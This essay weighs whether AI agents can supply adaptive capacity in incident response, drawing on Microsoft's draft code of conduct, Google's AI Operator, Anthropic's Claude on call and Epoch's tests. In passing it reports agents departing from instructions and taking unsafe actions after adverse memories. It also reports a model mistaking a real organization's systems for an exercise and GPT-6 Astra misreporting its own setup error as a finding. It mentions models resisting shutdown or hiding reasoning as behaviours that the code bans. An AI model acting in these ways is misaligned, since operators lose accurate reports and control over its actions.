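On September 14, 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models, with the guiding idea that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026). The code also bars models from using deception, collusion or any other means to escape human control.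 Models may not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning either, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026).

There are no results by which to judge Microsoft's draft code of conduct, because the company had not used it in training when Woollacott (2026) wrote *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Woollacott reports that Microsoft was still consulting the public and plans to apply a revised version to models from 2027.

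A resilience engineer would object that an agent which never departs from its rules is always working to rule, as employees sometimes do in a labor dispute. It stops whenever its instructions don't fit the situation, so it is brittle in circumstances nobody planned for. Stopping can also do harm, for example if the agent is halfway through converting a database.

Microsoft's best reply is that people can see when a task fails and can then finish it or change the rule, whereas a successful workaround may go unnoticed until it fails. A habit trained into a model also affects every customer that uses it, rather than the single ward affected by a nurse's workaround. On this view, the agent may be brittle on its own, but the deployed system, including its people, can still adapt.

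That reply works only if someone is free to take over, and an engineer who is interrupted too often may give the agent broader permissions.

Whether a strict or a flexible policy works better depends on how well the agent recognizes when a rule doesn't fit and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that rules block 50 of an agent's jobs. In 45 of them the rule doesn't fit the situation, and in the other 5 it protects something. A strict agent stops all 50 jobs, and each stop takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time. A flexible agent judges 80% of each group correctly, so it stops 9 of the 45 and 4 of the 5. The one job it should have stopped but didn't causes harm.

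Strict agent: 50 × 20 = 1,000 minutes

Flexible agent: 13 × 20 = 260 minutes, plus the cost of the harm

The flexible agent saves time overall if the harm sets people back by less than 740 minutes, or about 12 hours of work. A badly formatted sales report would take less time than that to fix, but a deleted database could do far more damage. The case for strictness is therefore strongest where an action is hard to reverse or affects people's ability to oversee the agent.

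The two sides are also partly talking about different kinds of rules. Microsoft's ban on cyberattacks doesn't make an order database brittle, but a rule that the agent must test backups in alphabetical order might, if time runs out before the agent reaches the most important one. A developer could mark which instructions limit the agent's authority and which only describe the usual method, and let the agent depart from the method as long as it reports doing so.

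US aviation regulations similarly allow the pilot in command to depart from the flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and the regulator can then demand a written report. Pilots have this permission in advance, so they don't have to invent it during an emergency. A comparable clause for agents would work only if they could recognize a genuine emergency. Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real organization's systems for part of an exercise, which is a good reason to keep the clause narrow at first.

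### Drift, and learning from workarounds

People often drift away from a procedure gradually. Somebody skips a check, nothing happens, and skipping it again seems reasonable. An agent without memory can't drift like this from one run to the next. It may skip the check often, but not because skipping it caused no trouble last time. During a long episode, however, agents move away from their instructions, as when the effect of reminders faded in Anthropic's replays.

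Memory makes it possible for agents to drift between episodes. In *Workerville*, agents followed bad precedents, but the researchers had supplied the adverse memories, so the experiment doesn't show that agents accumulate such precedents by themselves.

Remedies that work for people may not work for agents. When Luo and colleagues gave agents with adverse memories a supportive user and cautious teammates, the share of unsafe runs rose by 14.5 percentage points, and it rose in all six models. For agents with an adverse user, cautious teammates lowered the share by an average of 5.8 percentage points, but it fell in only three of the six models. Researchers who study human misconduct at work attribute it to a sense of injustice or a desire for revenge. Luo and colleagues point out that agents lack these motives in the human sense, so similar behavior can have very different causes.

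Researchers could test for drift directly by giving two copies of an agent the same runbook, with a slow check that finds nothing for 60 nights. One copy would keep its memory, and the other would start each night without it. If only the copy with memory skips the check more and more often, it has drifted. Researchers could then introduce a real fault on night 61 to see what harm the drift does.

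Designers can learn from an agent's workarounds even when they disapprove of them. People may stop mentioning a workaround once it becomes routine, but software keeps logging an agent's actions, so an engineer can count the departures at each step of a runbook. Suppose the retailer's agent skips step 4 on 50 of 60 nights. The engineer still has to find out why, because the count doesn't show the reason. If step 4 checks a disk that the retailer replaced last year, the engineer should delete the step. If it tests the backups and takes too long, the engineer should keep it and allow more time, or have an ordinary program run the tests.

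The agent's written reasoning may help with that, unless training has discouraged the model from mentioning its departures.

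## Could AI supply the adaptive capacity that people supply now?

When the retailer's agent keeps skipping a step in its runbook, an engineer finds out why and decides what to change. The engineer also takes over when the agent stops, and calls in other teams when the trouble spreads beyond the database. This work draws on adaptive capacity, the potential to change how one works when plans no longer fit the situation, and people currently supply most of it. An AI that could supply it would be valuable, since few organizations have enough experienced people available in the middle of the night.

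### Why resilience engineers expect to keep people

The standard view in resilience engineering is that people fill the gaps every design leaves, and that automating a task moves this work rather than removing it. The retailer's engineer no longer writes clean-up queries but now sets the agent's permissions, reads its summaries and repairs what it breaks.

The software engineer Fred Hebert applies this view to language models in *AI* (2025), a post on the blog My bad opinions about where people belong in automated systems. He expects AI to change people's work and create new weaknesses rather than replace the workers. One reason is a "context gap": developers build automation around a narrow, controlled picture of the world and gradually widen it, while people start with the whole situation and narrow it down until they can solve the problem. Somebody therefore has to keep telling the automation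 about things outside its picture, for example that it may be better to leave a service down than to restart it and corrupt its data.

Hebert thinks the worst role for a person is supervising the machine. People grow complacent when they supervise something that usually works, and then have to take over when the work is hardest. Hebert prefers tools that add to work a person is already doing. Software that summarizes an incident discourages people from piecing together what happened, so Hebert would rather have software that checks a summary they wrote for omissions.

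Woods argued more urgently in slides from December 2025 that software's misbehavior has larger consequences as the software becomes more capable and people give it more authority. He also argued that AI developers overestimate their algorithms' competence and underestimate how many anomalies and surprises the real world contains. He cites a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed people's performance depending on how difficult the problem was, and the AI's explanations didn't improve their joint performance. In the aviation re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues, crews that had difficulty reconfiguring the automation could receive control from it late, abruptly and in large steps.

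These are good reasons to divide the work carefully, but they don't show that AI can't adapt. The aviation cases involved older automation. Hebert ignores how fast models are improving, because a company has to run its systems with the tools it has today. That is sensible for a buyer, but it leaves open what later models could do.

### Why AI might be different

Earlier automation couldn't reinterpret a situation. MCAS, the system in the two 737 MAX crashes, couldn't account for the possibility that its sensor had failed. A language model can read an error log, a supplier's email and the source code within a few minutes, and suggest that an apparent payment fault is really a date-handling bug. The chief executive of iLert, which built such an agent, argues in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026) that new incidents are too unpredictable for rule-based runbooks and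 require models that reason.

Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety also provides a theoretical argument, and Murphy (2025) lists it among the reasons to believe in AI operators in *What do we do, now that we're happy?*, a talk to reliability engineers. Under this law, a controller can keep a system steady only if its responses are at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. A general model has a much larger repertoire of responses than a runbook and draws on knowledge of more fields than any single engineer has studied.

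An AI can also work at any hour, and a company can start 50 copies of it in the time it takes to wake one engineer. It makes more sense to compare the AI with the person who would otherwise respond than with an ideal expert. That person may have been asleep five minutes ago and may have already dealt with one failure that night. Murphy also warns that people in every specialty think their own work is safe from automation, much as most drivers think they drive better than average, and resilience engineers may be making the same mistake.

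The range of tasks current models can do gives this case some support. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. But this standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. A hospital that adapts to a bus crash has to move beds and persuade another ward to lend its nurses, so even a model that fully met the standard would supply only part of what the hospital needs.

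### Replacing people or adding to what they can do

An AI can increase a team's adaptive capacity even if it can't replace anyone on the team. Hebert distinguishes automation that augments a person, such as a blind-spot alert in a car, from automation that augments a machine, such as software that adds servers when traffic rises. The alert lets a driver handle more situations, but when the server software reaches its limits, the operator faces a harder problem than before.

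Overall success rates can hide the difference. In this invented example, a company records how many of 100 incidents it resolves within an hour.

| Who responds | 90 familiar incidents | 10 new kinds of incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Agent alone | 74 | 1 | 75 |
| Both together | 80 | 8 | 88 |

If the company replaced its engineers with AI, the total number of incidents resolved would rise from 70 to 75, but it would resolve only one new kind of incident instead of eight. A manager who looked only at the total would call the replacement a success. As Woods's theory would suggest, a fair test has to report results for familiar and new kinds of incident separately.

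### Google's AI Operator

Site reliability engineers, who keep large computer systems running, have tried AI in this role more than most professions. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how Google uses an agent called AI Operator as the first responder to alerts:

1. The agent runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents.
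2. It settles on a probable cause and chooses a remedy, such as moving traffic away from a faulty group of machines.
3. A separate control program does a dry run, confirms that there is an open incident and checks for conflicting actions.
4. If the remedy goes ahead, the agent waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't.
5. If the agent can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried.

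Google ranks such systems by how much they do without a person.

| Level | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitors | Everything else |
| 1 | Also investigates | Choose the remedy and carry it out |
| 2 | Also carries out the remedy | Approve it first |
| 3 | Also decides, in well-defined cases | Handle new situations |
| 4 | Manages whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones | Set limits and step in if necessary |

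AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. If the control program detects unusual risk, it stops the agent from acting on its own and requests an engineer's approval. Engineers can also pause all agents at once with a "Red Button".

Google's published results are for tools that help people. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause shortened the average time to contain an incident by 10%. AI-generated dashboards shortened it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents but give no success rate.

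AI Operator is more flexible than a retry rule because it can try another remedy when one fails. But Google lets it act alone only in scenarios people have defined in advance, and has it hand the problem to an engineer when it can't work out how to proceed. Most of what Google has automated is therefore robustness, while engineers still provide graceful extensibility.

### Claude on call at Anthropic

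Alex Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep Claude running, said in his March 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude cannot fix Anthropic's incidents, and pointed out that his team was still hiring. He found Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at interpreting it.

His best example of gathering evidence comes from New Year's Eve, when Claude Opus 4.5 was returning server errors and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the errors to a fault in image processing, then noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts. Claude looked up when those accounts had signed up and found roughly 4,000 created in the same period with the same email pattern, most of which had not yet sent a request. It concluded that this was fraud and the errors were a side effect. Palcuie would have reported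 a software bug and stopped investigating.

Claude did more than search quickly, because it changed the question from why the software was failing to who was making it fail. An engineer with a narrower idea of the job missed that. Claude's change of question is a good counterexample to any claim that models can't reinterpret a situation.

The failure Palcuie describes involves the cache where Anthropic's servers keep the results of processing earlier text. If a user adds 500 tokens to a conversation of 50,000, a server with the cache processes only the new tokens, but a server that has lost it has to process all 50,500, about 100 times as much work. On his graphs, requests double at the moment errors appear, and each time Claude has concluded that demand rose and that Anthropic needs more servers, when the real problem is the lost cache.

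Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times for confusing correlation with causation in this kind of incident. A written note fixes the mistake here, but he expects Claude to repeat it in the other 99 kinds. A new colleague would probably believe Claude's explanation and add servers. Palcuie concedes that people struggle with this too, and that he recognizes this outage because he has seen it so often.

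Anthropic's undated product page, *Claude on call*, gives a more favorable account. According to the page, Claude is now the first responder when the company's systems for building and testing software fail. Half of its first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the quickest identify the cause within 4 minutes. Claude reads a file of lessons from past incidents before each investigation and adds to it afterward. When the fix is a code change, Claude usually proposes it, and an engineer reviews and releases it.

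The product page doesn't state how often the first analysis is right, and Anthropic sells the software involved. Still, the two accounts are compatible. A failed software test is usually less urgent than an outage of Claude itself, and a team that sees similar failures every week can write down what it learns. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that someone had switched on a new setting that morning, which an engineer could safely switch off. In Anthropic's own setup, people still have to suggest hypotheses when Claude gets the cause wrong.

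### Testing diagnosis

Companies that sell AI responders often quote benchmark scores based on past incidents. Palcuie objects that some of these benchmarks give the model a neatly packaged problem, which an engineer never gets at 3 a.m. Hebert makes the same complaint about medical tests in which an AI diagnoses patients from a chart. Someone else has already examined the patient and decided what to record, so the test leaves out much of the work.

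Google's internal benchmark avoids some of these weaknesses. Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent real incidents. A remedy counts as correct only if it matches the verified one exactly, down to the program and version to roll back, so an agent gets no credit for vaguely suggesting a rollback. A second model grades the investigation. But requiring an exact match with what engineers did can penalize an agent that found a different remedy that would have worked. And since the answers come from incidents that people resolved, the test can't show whether an agent could resolve one that people couldn't.

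Accuracy on single steps can also be misleading. Murphy cites the objection that 95% accuracy isn't good enough when an agent has to succeed repeatedly. If an incident takes 20 steps and any error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 36% of incidents (0.95²⁰). The rate is higher if the agent notices and corrects some of its errors, so a benchmark should include mistakes partway through and measure recovery from them.

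### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met those standards on any task in November. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

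An earlier round in October used 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% of what Epoch requires. The models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. One failure closely resembles Palcuie's cache problem, because in both cases the model had the evidence it needed but attributed a fault in the setup to something else. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

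Epoch's tasks, which include designing graphics and planning research, don't involve rescuing a failing computer system, so they are only indirect evidence about adaptive capacity. They are relevant because incidents are also open-ended, and the models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. Hong and colleagues treat a score of 65% as a failed task because a person has to find and fix the remaining faults. That standard matters most when judging whether AI could replace the person, since the same output may still save that person hours. Models are also becoming able to do more of this work. Epoch removed one charting task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

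### Copies of one model can fail together

A company that gives an AI all of one kind of work becomes dependent on it. Hebert compares this to relying on a "hero", the one engineer who knows everything and can never take a vacation. If the AI fails, the company may have no practical workaround. Anthropic has an unusual version of this problem, because whenever Claude is down, Palcuie has to repair it without Claude's help.

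Murphy sees the same risk across companies, because many may come to rely in a crisis on a few central platforms that all respond alike. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a responder that is unavailable on 1% of days. If each has its own staff and their absences are unrelated, about 10 companies lack a responder on a typical day, and the others can help them. If all 1,000 use one AI provider, they all have a responder on 99 days out of 100 and all lack one on the remaining day. Average availability is the same in both cases, but when the shared provider is unavailable, no company has spare capacity to help another.

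One reply is that people also share training, habits and mistakes. Another is that companies can use different models. Google requires the agent that writes a program to be separate from the agent that tests it, so that they don't pass on each other's biases. This helps if the first agent's reasoning would mislead the second, but it helps less if both run on the same model and have the same blind spot. In Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, a different model often, but not reliably, stopped where the original would have continued. Using different models therefore reduces the problem, but companies must then maintain more than one system.

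### People lose skill when they seldom intervene

Palcuie worries that engineers will learn nothing from an incident if Claude finds the fault and suggests the fix, and they only approve it. Junior engineers would miss the easy incidents that prepare them for hard ones. Senior engineers would lose practice, and also the strong incentive to fix a fault's cause that comes from being woken by it.

Suppose five engineers share 100 incidents a year, or 20 each. If an agent takes over the 90 easiest, each engineer handles only two, both difficult. Hebert cites research in which people who studied with language models did worse on tests when the models were taken away than people who had never used them. The effect disappeared when researchers designed the prompts to help people learn.

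Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially, and want engineers to design limits and tests for agents instead. Murphy asks whether these skills are more like long division, which most people can safely leave to a calculator, or like surgery. The answer depends on whether people still have to take over. At Google they do, because AI Operator escalates the incidents it can't explain, and the engineers who receive them need the same skills that Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose not to preserve.

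A company's engineers could maintain those skills by handling some ordinary incidents without the agent, just as NASA's mission controllers rehearsed for anomalies. This would slow the company's average response, which a manager who judges the team by speed may not accept. If models eventually handled unfamiliar incidents better than people do, the loss of skill would matter less, except when the models were unavailable.

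### Agents lack authority and a stake in the outcome

During an outage, someone may have to decide which customers lose service so that others can keep it. An engineer can make that choice because the company has given them the authority and will hold them responsible. In a workshop reported in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts concluded that effective oversight requires a responsible person with the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure for escalating problems. Agents make each of these harder to provide. An agent may act faster than anyone can review, and another company may hold the logs.

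Authority is the easier part to fix because an organization can grant it. Google gradually gives agents more freedom after they perform well on verified incidents. The organization would remain responsible for the result, as it is when an employee makes a mistake.

Giving an AI agent a stake in the outcome is harder, but it isn't clear that a responder needs one. Fear of blame can make people hide errors or delay a risky decision, and an agent without that fear might act sooner. A stake matters more after the incident. Hebert suggests identifying who is accountable by asking who has to learn and change things afterward. If engineers do all the learning and fixing, Hebert considers the AI a tool and not an independent agent. Jenkins and colleagues propose agents that warn people before risky decisions and report their own part in a failure. Such agents could provide evidence for accountability,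 but an engineer would still have to decide how to act on it.

### AI also creates work that demands adaptation

In November 2026, organizations were rushing to fix security flaws that AI tools had found. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

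*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), links some limited outages to repairs of flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems at the National Security Agency did not "come back up" after this patching, though the agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft said that its large outage that month did not stem from AI, and the government and companies found no evidence that the outages were related. AI's role is therefore real in a few outages but unproven for the wave as a whole. The flaws also existed before AI found them, and leaving them unpatched would have exposed systems to attack.

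The amount of software that AI writes also creates extra work, though more slowly. Palcuie mentions the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies write more, so more of it can break. Google is preparing for four times as many code changes. At that volume, rolling back a faulty change, one of its simplest remedies, becomes less useful because it may also remove dozens of later changes, including security fixes. Engineers then have less capacity for maneuver while the number of incidents grows.

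AI can meet some of the demand it creates. But if a company makes four times as many changes and each is half as likely to cause an incident, it will still have twice as many incidents.

If the agent resolves 60% alone: 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times the old workload for people

If the agent resolves 40% alone: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times the old workload

The company's engineers benefit only if the agent handles more than half of the incidents, and even then they may be left with the hardest ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want AI to write small, targeted repairs so that engineers don't have to undo everything. But Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by the Associated Press, thinks AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. If that remains true, the need for repairs will grow faster than AI's ability to make them.

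### Limits that better models could remove

Some of these weaknesses are specific to current models. Palcuie learned to suspect the cache by seeing many outages. A model could learn the same from many companies' incident records, or by testing whether errors fall when an engineer restores the cache. Models' judgment on open-ended work is also improving. Resilience theory does not imply that a person must be the one to recognize a new kind of failure.

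Lack of context is partly a weakness of the model and partly a result of what people give it. A better model might ask more questions, but it still couldn't use facts that nobody had recorded or told it. An organization or a legislature has to settle questions of authority and liability, however capable the models become.

Every agent, human or artificial, also has a limited view and finite resources, so Woods recommends that all agents adapt before they reach saturation. Copies of a model can add capacity only while there is computing power to run them. Suppose a provider has room for 10,000 extra agents, and each company in trouble starts 20. On an ordinary day, 100 companies need 2,000 agents, which the provider can easily supply. If a large cloud service fails and 2,000 companies need help at once, they need 40,000 agents, and the provider can supply only a quarter of them. The provider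 may also depend on the cloud service that failed.

More intelligence also doesn't make a backup restore instantly or let two teams use the same spare server at once. Copies of a model can diagnose a problem in parallel, but they have to try their remedies on the same damaged system. An organization can keep more in reserve only by paying for servers, staff or computing power that it doesn't use on an ordinary day. A company that dismisses its engineers because an agent handles most incidents has cut that reserve, though its figures may improve every month until it needs those engineers.
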